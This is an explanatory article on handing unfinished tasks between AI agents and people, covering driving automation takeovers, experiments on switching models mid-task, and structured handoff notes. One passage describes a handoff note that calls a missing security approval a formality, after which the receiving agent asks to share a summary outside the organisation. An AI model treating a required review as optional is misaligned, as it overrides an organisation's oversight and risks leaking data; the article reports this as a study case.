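# Handing an unfinished task between AI systems and humans partway through

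## What changes hands when a task is passed on unfinished

A handoff transfers responsibility for a partly finished task from a sender to a receiver, who continues it. Either may be a person or an AI system. Handoffs between people are familiar, as when a nurse ends a shift or a lawyer leaves a case to a colleague. Engineers and psychologists began to study handoffs from machines to people when factories and aircraft acquired automatic control, and returned to the subject with cars that drive themselves part of the time. In 2026, several research groups ran experiments in which one language model stops partway through a job and another continues it. All of this research bears on what makes unfinished work resumable, meaning that a receiver can complete it correctly without much effort to reconstruct what the sender knew.

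Delegating a fresh task differs from a handoff because the receiver gets instructions and an untouched starting point, with no earlier work to understand. The person or system that delegates also often stays responsible for the result. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes one version, in which a lead model sends narrow questions to subordinate models. Each subordinate starts with an empty record and returns a condensed summary, while the lead model keeps the task throughout. Reviewing finished work is different too, because a reviewer has to understand someone else's work only in order to judge it and can send it back, whereas the receiver in a handoff also has to complete it.

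Handoff is harder to distinguish from review in practice, because a receiver may not know whether the work is finished. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had a model work on 75 real programming problems and interrupted it at 181 points. At 110 of those points, the repair was incomplete. At 61, the program already passed the official tests, so the receiver's job was to leave the repair intact. At the other 10, the sender had broken something that used to work. The original task description was the same in all three situations.

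Handoffs run in three directions, one of which is from model to human. For example, a car drives itself through a traffic jam while the person behind the wheel watches a video. When the car meets a situation it wasn't designed to handle, it issues a takeover request (the signal that the driver must resume control) and begins to slow down. The driver stops watching the video and starts to steer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) describe this sequence in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and call the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input the takeover time.

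In a handoff from human to model, someone planning a family holiday books the flights and two of the three hotels, then asks an AI agent to arrange the rest. In a handoff from model to model, a customer asks an online shop to change a delivery address and report back. One model changes the address, and another takes over with only the report left to do. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used a case like this in a simulated order service.

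### What the receiver inherits

A receiver may inherit four things, some much easier to pass on than others. The easiest is the environment state, which is whatever the work has changed so far, such as the booked hotels, the new address in the shop's database, the edited files of a program, or the speed and position of a car. It reaches the receiver whether or not anyone describes it, and a receiver with the right access can inspect it.

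The sender's knowledge of how the work reached its current state is harder to pass on. KC and Budathoki give an example of a note that one coding agent might leave for another partway through repairing a program. The program handles an unusual input wrongly. The sender has changed one branch of the code in one file, run the relevant test and seen it fail, and does not know whether the change has broken anything that worked before. The note recommends looking at the failed test, revising the change and testing again.

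Without the note, the receiver finds the altered file and, if an older version exists, can see which lines differ. Those lines could equally be a repair that the sender tested and considered complete, a repair that failed its test a minute ago, or an experiment that the sender meant to undo. The receiver has to run the tests again and guess what the sender intended. KC and Budathoki measured this added effort by giving receivers the same files with and without a record of the earlier work.

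Some of what a sender knows does not appear in the work files. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes an agent that worked for several days on a program to model the early universe. One sample log entry records that the agent tried a numerical method, found the equations unsuited to it and switched to another. The program would contain only the replacement. A later session with the program but without the log would have no reason to avoid the abandoned method, and Mishra-Sharma warns that without such entries successive sessions will repeat the same failed attempts. This is a practitioner's advice, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it is hard to see how the program alone could prevent the repetition.

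The receiver must also respect choices and restrictions settled earlier in the task. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who selects a plan for a project and later changes the region it applies to. The plan still applies, but to the new region. Reopening the choice of plan wastes the user's time, and using the old region gives a wrong answer.

Restrictions need more care, because the receiver has to know what each one forbids and what would lift it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an office task in which someone wants a summary to reach a vendor before a deadline. Sharing it outside the organisation requires a security review, and a reviewer has found that the approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the receiving agent asks to send the summary.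 The note told the agent that the approval was missing, but not that the summary could not be shared without it.

The last things passed on are the open obligations, meaning whatever the original request requires that nobody has done yet. For the shop this is the report to the customer, and for the holiday it is the third hotel. A receiver finds them by comparing what the user asked for with what is already in place, so it needs both the original request and accurate knowledge of the environment state. Otherwise, it will skip any step it wrongly believes is complete, and it may repeat a completed step it doesn't know about.

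*Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a shared workspace for teams of coding agents, with a handoff command that packages the progress made, the files touched, the decisions taken, the open questions and the reason the task exists. According to the paper, the reason is most easily lost in a transfer. The suggested next steps are explicitly non-binding, and the receiver chooses its own method. Marking them this way is useful because a receiver may ignore the sender's advice about method but not a missing approval, and a note that mixes the two makes them hard to tell apart.

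### Agents, trajectories and the context window

How much a model can use of what it is handed depends on how agents work. Anthropic defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. At each turn, the model reads the text so far and writes a command, for example to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text for the model to read on its next turn. The trajectory is the full record of the model's messages, its tool calls and the results it saw.

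The simplest handoff would give the receiver the sender's entire trajectory. This is possible for short jobs, but trajectories grow quickly and can exceed the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. When KC and Budathoki included the trajectory, the receiver's opening instructions had a median length of about 87,000 characters, compared with about 7,200 without it, and the longest ran to 471,000. These were modest jobs, rated at 15 minutes to four hours of work, and the sender had not finished them.

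Anthropic reports that models recall information from the context window less accurately as the number of tokens rises, even when all the text fits, and that every model shows this decline to some degree. It attributes the decline partly to the models' architecture, which relates each token to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² pairwise relationships, so doubling its length quadruples the number the model has to capture. Anthropic also attributes the decline to training, in which models typically see more short texts than long ones.

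Agents on long jobs therefore hand work over to themselves. This is called compaction: the agent summarises its record as its context window fills up, then continues from the summary in a new window. Anthropic describes a version for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved faults and implementation details but drops redundant tool results. The agent also keeps the five files it opened most recently. The model and the files are unchanged, but the agent now knows only what the summary preserved about its earlier work, so it is in much the same position as a different model new to the task. Anthropic acknowledges that overly aggressive compaction can remove details that turn out to be important later.

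Separate working sessions create the same gap. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Mishra-Sharma cites a project in which Claude built a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, over roughly 2,000 sessions. Handoffs from model to model are thus ordinary within a single long project, even when nobody has decided to change models.

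### Who must watch the road

The most exact vocabulary for handoffs to people comes from driving. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard classification, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here, and they differ in who must watch the road.

At level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and step in whenever safety requires it. At level 3, conditional driving automation, the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the system is on and can do something else. That person must drive when the system requests it, according to the summary chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign.

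The levels describe roles, so a car's skill does not determine its level. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) describes a Mercedes system that can drive through a city from starting point to destination. Mercedes classes it as level 2 because the driver must still pay attention and take over when needed. Level 3 is arriving more slowly. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, that Volkswagen had received a permit to test a level 3 system in the Chinese city of Hefei and was aiming for deliveries in 2027. A driver's behaviour does not change the level either. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while using a driver assistance system is neglecting the role of driver but still has it.

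The distinction also determines whether a handoff, strictly speaking, takes place. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving level 2 driving systems, the driver remains responsible throughout. A driver who takes the wheel at level 2 is therefore correcting the system and has no responsibility to take back. At level 3, the car takes over the whole driving task and later hands it back to the driver.

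The person's practical difficulty may be much the same in both cases. The introduction to the UN regulation warns that as a level 2 system improves, its driver is likely to trust it more and supervise it less closely. The regulation therefore requires such systems to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. It acknowledges that this monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

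### The out-of-the-loop effect

People who only supervise an automatic system lose track of the situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop effect. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, mostly in terms of industrial plants. Manual skills fade without use. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators need time to learn the plant's current state, so they might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. They also usually have to take over because something is wrong, so they need more than average skill when lack of practice has left them with less.

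Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and cases, whereas *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, and examined how people coped when it failed. Poorer awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people absorb less from watching decisions than from making them. If they are right, a driver who has watched the road for an hour may still know less about the traffic than one who has been steering.

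## Deciding whether to continue with another model or start again

An agent may get stuck partway through a task, or it may be doing well but cost more than the remaining work justifies. Whoever runs it can then let it carry on, have another model take over the unfinished work, or have another model discard that work and start again from the original request. Passing a task from a cheaper, weaker model to a stronger one is called escalation, and the reverse is called downshift. Several coding products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let users switch models mid-task with a single command.

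Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, ran what they believe is the first systematic study of switching models partway through long coding tasks. Weaker models benefited from a stronger model's unfinished work, but stronger models benefited much less from a weaker model's, and with one pair of models it was cheaper to start again. Ganz and colleagues call the extra cost and lost quality of a switch the handoff tax. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, instead use the phrase for the loss that occurs when one agent passes a summary to another running the same model.

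### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source programs. Each problem comes with tests that check whether a repair works and an estimate of how long a person would need to fix it. Ganz and colleagues paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. One model in the pair started each task and the other took over at one of seven switch points.

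The switch points are percentiles of the starting model's own run lengths, from the 5th to the 50th, calculated separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. A fixed number of steps would have fallen at different stages of a run for different models, since Haiku takes more than twice as many steps as Opus. On a medium task, Haiku handed over after 35 steps at the earliest switch point and 66 at the latest, compared with 8 and 23 for Opus.

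The receiver always inherited the edited files, along with one of four kinds of history: the full trajectory, a summary written by the sender, a summary the receiver wrote itself after reading the trajectory, or only a short message that a previous agent had worked on the task and left its changes in place. With seven switch points and two directions, this made 56 combinations for each pair of models. Adding each model working alone brought the total to 58 configurations per pair, and running them all on 500 tasks for both pairs took 58,000 runs.

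If the starting model finishes before the switch point, no handoff takes place, so Ganz and colleagues left those runs out and compared every option on the remaining tasks. Haiku's own pass rate therefore differs between the escalation results (60.7%) and the downshift results (54.6%). The downshift comparison includes only tasks that Opus had not yet finished, which tend to be harder.

Two formulas put the results on a common scale:

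quality recovery = 100 × (handoff's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate) ÷ (stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate)

cost-savings retention = 100 × (stronger model's cost − handoff's cost) ÷ (stronger model's cost − weaker model's cost)

A recovery of 0 means the handoff did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 means it matched the stronger one. A retention of 100 means the handoff was as cheap as the weaker model, and a negative retention means it cost more than using the stronger model throughout.

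When Opus received Haiku's full history, the handoff solved 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 60.7% for Haiku alone and 79.2% for Opus alone. The handoff therefore recovered 8.5 of a possible 18.5 points, or 46%. Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they calculated the ratio at each of the seven switch points and averaged the results with equal weight. Recovery averaged 57% over the three earliest points and 39% over the four later ones. Dividing the averaged pass rates gives a lower figure because it puts slightly more weight on the later points, where the gap between the two models was wider.

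In the same case, a task cost $0.40 with Haiku, $0.72 with Opus and $1.61 with the handoff. Avoiding Opus could have saved at most 32 cents a task, but the handoff cost 89 cents more than Opus. That puts retention of the possible saving at about −280%, or −285% when averaged over the switch points.

### Escalation

The table shows the main options once a weaker model has started a task, with the stronger model working alone for comparison. It leaves out the receiver's own summary, which did no better than the sender's in either pair and cost more.

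| Option | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model carries on | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model continues with full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Stronger model continues with sender's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Stronger model continues with edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
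| Stronger model starts again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Stronger model used from the beginning | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

For the Claude pair, continuing with the full history costs 71 cents more per task than starting again, and its solve rate is ten percentage points lower. Letting Haiku finish the whole task, discarding the result and then running Opus from scratch would also be cheaper than continuing, at $1.12. The total for each option includes about 18 cents already spent on Haiku by the time of the switch. From that point, continuing costs another $1.43 and starting again costs another $0.72.

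The choice is less one-sided for the GPT pair. Sol costs about eight times as much per task as Luna, whereas Opus costs only about twice as much as Haiku, so avoiding some of Sol's work saves more. Continuing with the full history lets a user pay less for a partial improvement. It costs $0.36, compared with $0.51 for starting again, and recovers only 36% of the quality gap.

Ganz and colleagues estimated the restarts rather than running them. They took the result and cost of a run in which the stronger model had worked alone, then added the cost of the weaker model's steps. This is a fair approximation for a program whose files can be restored, but not for a task in which the first agent has already sent a message or made a payment.

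Removing the weaker model's history while keeping its edits raised recovery from 47% to 64% for Claude and from 36% to 84% for GPT. Pass rates rose by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points (9.2 to 15.4), respectively. The files were the same in both conditions, so the loss must come from reading the history. The likely reason is that a weaker model's reasoning can bias the stronger model towards the same mistakes, which is why the stronger model in *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) always restarts from the original task.

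Telling Opus, the stronger model, about the switch made little difference. The full-history condition didn't announce the change of model. When Ganz and colleagues added a message to tell Opus that a different model had produced the preceding work, which might have made it more sceptical, the pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5% and the cost from $1.62 to $1.67.

The weaker model's edits do not look very valuable either. For GPT, keeping them instead of starting again saved one cent but solved four percentage points fewer tasks. For Claude, it saved nine cents but solved about seven points fewer. With the full history, recovery fell from 57% at the early switch points to 39% at the later ones for Claude, and from 44% to 30% for GPT, so if a user is going to escalate a coding task, it is better to do it early.

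Hard tasks may be an exception. On problems rated at more than an hour of human work, Opus cost less when it took over with a summary or only the files than when it did the whole task, and it recovered 65% to 74% of the quality gap. Each comparison uses about 24 tasks, and Ganz and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

### Downshift

When a weaker model takes over from a stronger one, the full history is worth having. Haiku solved 54.6% of the tasks alone and 65.6% when it took over from Opus, while the cost rose only from $0.41 to $0.51. Opus alone solved 75.8% for $0.85. The handoff closed about half of the quality gap between the two models and kept about 80% of the saving from using Haiku.

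Luna solved 63.6% of its tasks alone and 81.0% after taking over from Sol, which solved 85.8% alone. The handoff therefore closed 79% of the gap between them, but it kept only 14% of the saving from using Luna alone, costing $0.41 a task against Sol's $0.47. Late switching probably explains much of the lost saving. Sol finished a task in only 18 steps on average, and the earliest switch on a medium task came after ten steps, when most of the expensive work was already done.

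Dropping the stronger model's history had the opposite effect to dropping the weaker one's. Recovery fell from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT, although the receiver still had all the edited files. Haiku's cost also rose from $0.51 to $0.59 a task. The stronger model's record evidently contained guidance that the weaker model couldn't reconstruct from the files.

Waiting longer before a downshift helped Haiku. Recovery with the full history rose from 35% at the early switch points to 61% at the later ones, while the share of the saving kept fell only from 83% to 77%. For the GPT pair, recovery barely changed with timing.

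### Where the extra money goes

The model rereads the whole record at every turn, so a long history makes each later turn more expensive. Providers reduce this cost with a cache, which stores the processed form of text the model has already read, so they can charge much less when the model reads it again. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 published runs by coding agents and estimated that 98.6% of the input could be served from a cache.

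A new model can't use the previous model's cache, so the entire history is billed at full price on the first turn after a switch and at the lower cached rate on every later turn. Kumar and Pandey's example uses prices of $3.00 per million tokens for new text and $0.30 for cached text. At those prices, a history of 50,000 tokens would cost 15 cents on the first turn and 1.5 cents on each later turn. A stronger model usually has higher prices as well.

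The measurements fit this account. Each step that Opus took after the switch cost 2.2 times as much with Haiku's full history as with Haiku's summary, while the number of steps was similar. For Sol the ratio was 1.6. In downshifts, Ganz and colleagues found that the extra cost came from extra steps. Without the stronger model's history, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary, and Luna took twice as many, at about the same cost per step. Both were probably repeating work to find out what the stronger model had already found, which is the effort KC and Budathoki set out to measure.

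For the same reason, switching to a cheaper model can be uneconomic. If the new model must read a long record at full price, while the old model can read it from cache at typically a tenth of its list price, a model with a list price five times lower can cost more for a single turn. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) gives the general condition that the gain in price or quality must exceed the lost cache plus the cost of moving the work. The paper assumes a value for the cost of moving and does not measure it.

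### When requirements or evidence arrive during the task

In SWE-bench, the whole request is available at the start, so a weak model can settle on a wrong approach straight away. Ganz and colleagues also tested full-history handoffs on two kinds of task in which information arrives later.

The first set has 535 tasks from the Lost in Conversation (LiC) benchmark, including writing code, querying databases and solving mathematical problems. The user reveals the requirements one at a time, and only the final answer is scored. The Claude pair did better with escalation, which recovered 86% of the quality gap and kept 36% of the saving. Downshift recovered only 31% of the gap and kept 53% of the saving. At least one requirement always arrives after the switch, so only the model that finishes the task sees the complete request and can solve it. It therefore matters more that this model is strong.

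BrowseComp is a set of obscure questions whose answers require a long web search. The model has the full question from the start but gathers evidence as it searches. Ganz and colleagues tested the GPT pair on 200 of these questions. Escalation recovered 95.8% of the quality gap, so the weaker model's search did little harm to the final answers.

Continuing still cost more than using Sol throughout, with a retention of −30%, compared with −8.5% for stopping Luna and restarting with Sol. After inheriting 23 steps of Luna's research, Sol needed 30.4 more steps on average, only three fewer than the 33.4 it needed when it started afresh. Downshift did better, recovering 57% of the gap and keeping 77% of the saving. Ganz and colleagues did not test summaries or removing the history on either kind of task, so it is unknown whether a stronger model would also do better there without the weaker model's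 record.

### Changing models in a conversation

Coding handoffs mix the effects of inherited text and inherited files. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with no files to inherit. They tested every ordered pair of nine models from several companies. Model A wrote every reply except the last, which model B wrote. They call the resulting nine-by-nine grid a switch matrix.

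The effect of a switch is the score when A begins and B finishes, minus the score when B writes the whole conversation, averaged over the same 200 conversations. A negative value means B scored higher when it wrote the earlier replies itself. Khraishi and colleagues used two benchmarks, CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage, which it can see throughout. In Multi-IF, the model follows an instruction that gains requirements over three turns, such as a format or a required word, and succeeds only if it meets all of them.

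Changing only which model wrote the earlier replies shifted scores by between −8 and +13 percentage points on Multi-IF. On CoQA, it shifted a measure of overlap with the correct answer by up to about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 switches between different models, 16 had statistically significant effects at the 95% level on CoQA and 18 did on Multi-IF, compared with the three or four expected by chance on each. These effects can matter about as much as the choice between neighbouring model sizes.

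The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 started a conversation and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, finished it. GPT-5-nano succeeded in 33.3% of Multi-IF conversations that it wrote entirely and 46.5% of those that Sonnet had begun, the same rate Sonnet achieved alone. This resembles a downshift in coding, where a weak model also does better when it continues a strong model's work. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 7.6 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

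Khraishi and colleagues then asked whether it is necessary to test every pair of models. They fitted a simple equation, Δ = μ + α + β + ε, where Δ is the effect of a switch and μ is the average effect over all switches. The first model's influence, α, is how much it tends to help or harm whichever model follows it. The second model's susceptibility, β, is how much it tends to gain or lose from continuing any other model's conversation. The remainder, ε, is specific to the pair.

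For switches left out when fitting the equation, the two model-specific terms predicted 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. A company could get a rough estimate of the risk from two numbers per model, but it would underestimate some of the worst cases. For example, the equation predicts a loss of 4.6 points when Haiku follows GPT-5-nano, but the observed loss was 7.6. A model's influence was fairly consistent across the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but its susceptibility was not (about 0.2), so a model that copes well with inherited answers to questions may cope badly with inherited formatting rules.

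### How far the results carry

*The Handoff Tax* fixed its switch points in advance, whereas people usually escalate because something is going wrong. Haiku would have solved about 61% of the tasks in the escalation comparison on its own, so many handoffs interrupted runs that did not need help. The results do not show how much a stronger model recovers when a user escalates only the failing runs.

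Ganz and colleagues also ran each task only once in each setting, so their confidence intervals reflect differences among tasks but not how much results would vary if the same model repeated the same task. The dollar figures depend on the providers' prices and cache discounts, and the contrast between the Claude and GPT pairs shows how much these matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

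The closest thing to a replication is *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used different benchmarks and mostly newer models. The weaker model was Qwen 3.8 27B, small enough to run on a workstation, and the stronger ones were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. They switched models at points from 15% to 90% of the way through the starting model's run. The receiving model got the earlier record either in its context window or as a log file it could search.

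The asymmetry appeared again on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5% of them at $4.73 a task. When it took over from Qwen 30% of the way through, it solved 47.8% at $7.77 a task with the full record in its context window, and 62.0% at $4.45 with the log file. The log file was much better, but losing 11.5 percentage points to save 28 cents a task is still a poor trade. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.8% after taking over at the same point with the log file, compared with 68.1% alone, although its cost fell by only 6%.

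Passing work from the stronger model, Kimi, to the weaker one, Qwen, was more successful. Qwen alone solved 29.2% of the DeepSWE tasks. When it took over from Kimi 45% of the way through, it solved 72.6%, almost as many as Kimi alone, and the cost fell by 61.5%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues counted Qwen's work as free because it can run on local hardware, which overstates the savings. Their results are also noisy because they come from single runs on 113 tasks. GLM-5.3 alone, at maximum effort, solved 61.1% of DeepSWE in one comparison and 69.0% in another, so differences of a few points mean little. The 26-point drop when Kimi inherited Qwen's full record is far too large to dismiss as noise.

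### Choosing when to switch

Someone has to decide during the run whether to switch, without knowing how the run will end. Several groups have trained software to make this decision, and their methods differ in what they do with the unfinished work.

Son and colleagues let a weaker model work for up to four turns. A small model then reads the record of those turns and estimates how likely the weaker model is to succeed. If the estimate is too low, a stronger model starts again from the original task. The early turns are useful because problems with similar descriptions may need very different amounts of work, and this becomes clear only once an agent has looked at the files.

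Each method received a score on a scale where 0 is no better than mixing the two models in proportion to cost, and 1 means the stronger model's success rate at the weaker model's price. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the weaker model and Gemini 3 Pro as the stronger one, reading two turns raised the score from 0.627 to 0.780 on 100 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On another set of tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the weaker model, reading the early turns lowered the score from 0.626 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Whether reading the early turns helps seems to depend on the models and the tasks.

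*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) watches for longer before switching and lets the stronger model continue from the current state. The method adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, invalid commands and stalled progress. At each step, it multiplies the estimated probability that the stronger model can solve the task by the estimated probability that enough trouble has accumulated to justify a switch. When the product passes a threshold, the stronger model takes over for the rest of the task. The first estimate prevents an expensive handoff on a task that neither model is likely to complete.

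Lei and Huang tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They counted calls to each model, weighted by the model's size. A model with 9 billion parameters solved 12.7% of 134 tasks alone, and one with 27 billion solved 50.7%. Switching between them solved 45.5% with 72% of the larger model's weighted calls. A version of the *SWE-Router* method solved 35.8% with more weighted calls. This doesn't show that continuing beats restarting, because the two methods also differ in when they escalate. The measure also counts a call that reads a long inherited history the same as one that reads a short history, so it leaves out the expense that made escalation so unattractive for Opus.

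The stronger model can also take over for a single step before the weaker model resumes. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026), the smaller model proposes each action, but the larger model chooses the action whenever the smaller model's word probabilities suggest uncertainty. Passing about 15% of decisions to the larger model was enough to match its performance on ALFWorld and a set of simple navigation tasks. With Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger, the best version succeeded in 80.8% of ALFWorld episodes, compared with 68.3% for the smaller model alone. Passing on randomly chosen steps achieved 77.0%, so most of the gain came from occasional help, and the rest from choosing when to use it.

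*AgentCollab* (2026) has the working model assess its own progress at every step instead of using a separate detector. The stronger model makes the initial plan and takes over when the working model is stuck, and the task later returns to the cheaper model. Li, Jiang and colleagues found self-assessment unreliable for deciding when to switch from a stronger model to a cheaper one. They told each stronger model to hand over once the work was ready. Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 did so in 6, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all of them but still cost $3.75 a task, compared with $5.32 when it worked alone.

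To find out what makes work ready to pass down, the researchers looked at tasks that Qwen failed when it took over at one switch point but solved when it took over at the next. Three conditions recurred: a substantial piece of work existed, someone had run or inspected it and learned something, and only a local repair or check remained. The work did not have to be correct. In one task, GLM-5.3 had written a program to compress a file, but the compressed file could not be unpacked. Qwen failed when it took over at that point, but succeeded when it took over after GLM had traced the fault to one part of the code but not yet fixed it.

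Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise these conditions after every turn. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, it reduced costs by 65.9% on average. In 12 of the 22 combinations, accuracy improved or fell by less than 5% in relative terms. The savings do not depend only on treating Qwen as free. When the five stronger models handed over to GPT-5.6 Luna, a paid receiver, the cost on DeepSWE still fell by 67% to 74%.

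They also compared the detector with MTRouter, which can change model at every turn. For Kimi K3 and Qwen on DeepSWE, the detector's single handoff solved 72.6% of tasks for $1.28 each, while MTRouter solved 66.4% for $4.37 each. Most of that advantage came from switching once, in the right direction. Handing over after the same number of turns in every task solved 69.9% for $1.15 each, so letting the detector choose when to switch solved about three more tasks out of 113.

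## Writing down the state of unfinished work

A sender can give the receiver its full trajectory, a free-form prose summary, a structured note with fixed fields, or only the changed files. The trajectory leaves nothing out, so it is long and mixes abandoned ideas with results that still hold. Summaries and structured notes are much shorter. The writer of a summary chooses what to mention, but a structured note requires the writer to fill in the same fields every time, including awkward ones such as which tests failed.

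### The fields of a structured note

In KC and Budathoki's experiment, ordinary software fills in part of the structured notes from the log and the files, recording what changed, which test ran last and how it ended. A language model reads the log and writes the rest. This split protects the most important facts, such as test results, from the model's mistakes.

The table applies a slightly condensed version of their fields to an invented case. A hotel's billing program counts nights by dividing the hours of a stay by 24 and dropping the remainder. When the clocks go forward, a two-night stay lasts 47 hours, so the guest pays for one night. An agent has tried one repair, which failed, and has stopped partway through a second.

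| Field | Filled in by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Changed source files | Software | `billing/nights.py` |
| Other files left behind | Software | `check_dates.py`, a scratch file |
| Latest test command | Software | `pytest tests/test_nights.py` |
| Latest test result | Software | Spring test passed; autumn test failed (3 nights, should be 2) |
| Tested since the latest change? | Software | No |
| State of the task | Software | Unfinished |
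| Understanding of the problem | Model | Days are not always 24 hours long, so hours are the wrong thing to count |
| Work completed | Model | Replaced the division with a count of calendar dates |
| Failed attempts | Model | Rounding up instead of down: fixed spring, but broke autumn, when two nights last 49 hours |
| Remaining uncertainty | Model | Whether monthly invoices rely on same-day stays counting as zero nights |
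| What may need undoing | Model | If the date count fails, restore the original line, not the rounding-up version |
| Recommended next step | Model | Run the night tests, then the invoice tests |

The files would show the receiver the new date count but not the attempt at rounding up, which is an obvious thing to try if the date count causes problems. The entry on testing matters too, because a hasty summary might list the autumn test as failing, and the receiver would then look for a fault that the latest edit may already have fixed.

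The fields a note needs depend on the kind of work. *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system in which one model plans a task and delegates steps, such as grasping an object, to a second copy of itself. The copy reports the outcome and the reason for it, a current camera image, the choices it made and revised, and any unresolved issues. KC and Budathoki's note has no field for restrictions. The receiver also gets the original request, which includes any restrictions stated at the start, but a restriction that a user added halfway through would have no obvious place in the note.

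KC and Budathoki also told every receiver to treat the original request as the authority on what to do, and anything from the previous agent as historical evidence to check against the files. If the existing changes already did the job, the receiver was to keep them.

### Less effort, slightly more success

KC and Budathoki interrupted the sender at up to three points in each of their 75 repairs: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Only 31 repairs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in total. The sender was always Qwen3.6-27B. The receivers were Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B, all roughly the same size. With four formats at each point, each receiver had 724 runs.

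The two measures of effort were the number of events, counting each model action and each tool result as one event, and the total number of tokens the receiver read during its run.

| Receiver | What it got besides the request | Median events | Median tokens read | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| | Files and full trajectory | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
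| | Files and free summary | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| | Files and structured note | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Files only | 49 | 0.74 million | 42.5% |
| | Files and full trajectory | 21 | 0.30 million | 49.2% |
| | Files and free summary | 33 | 0.32 million | 44.2% |
| | Files and structured note | 39 | 0.32 million | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Files only | 175 | 3.94 million | 34.3% |
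| | Files and full trajectory | 73 | 1.66 million | 49.2% |
| | Files and free summary | 123 | 2.30 million | 43.6% |
| | Files and structured note | 125 | 2.30 million | 44.8% |

Any record of the earlier work reduced effort for every receiver. The Qwen rows are the most informative because the receiver was the same model as the sender. It presumably approached the problem in much the same way, yet it needed about twice as many events when it had only the files.

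The full trajectory is long, but it reduced the total reading because the receiver took fewer turns afterwards. The notes added less than 3,000 characters to the opening instructions of a typical run. The table leaves out the tokens used to write the notes, but a model has to read the trajectory only once, which takes perhaps 20,000 tokens and saves the receiver several hundred thousand.

KC and Budathoki also repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times each, and a record of the earlier work again reduced median events by 43% to 59%. When each of the three models acted as sender, the full trajectory reduced events in all nine pairings.

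The gains in solve rate are less certain. The notes added 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The full trajectory added 6.1 points for Qwen (p = 0.035) and 6.6 for Gemma (p = 0.029). All three formats significantly improved Devstral's solve rate, by 9.4 to 14.9 points. KC and Budathoki ran nine such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would leave only the Devstral results significant.

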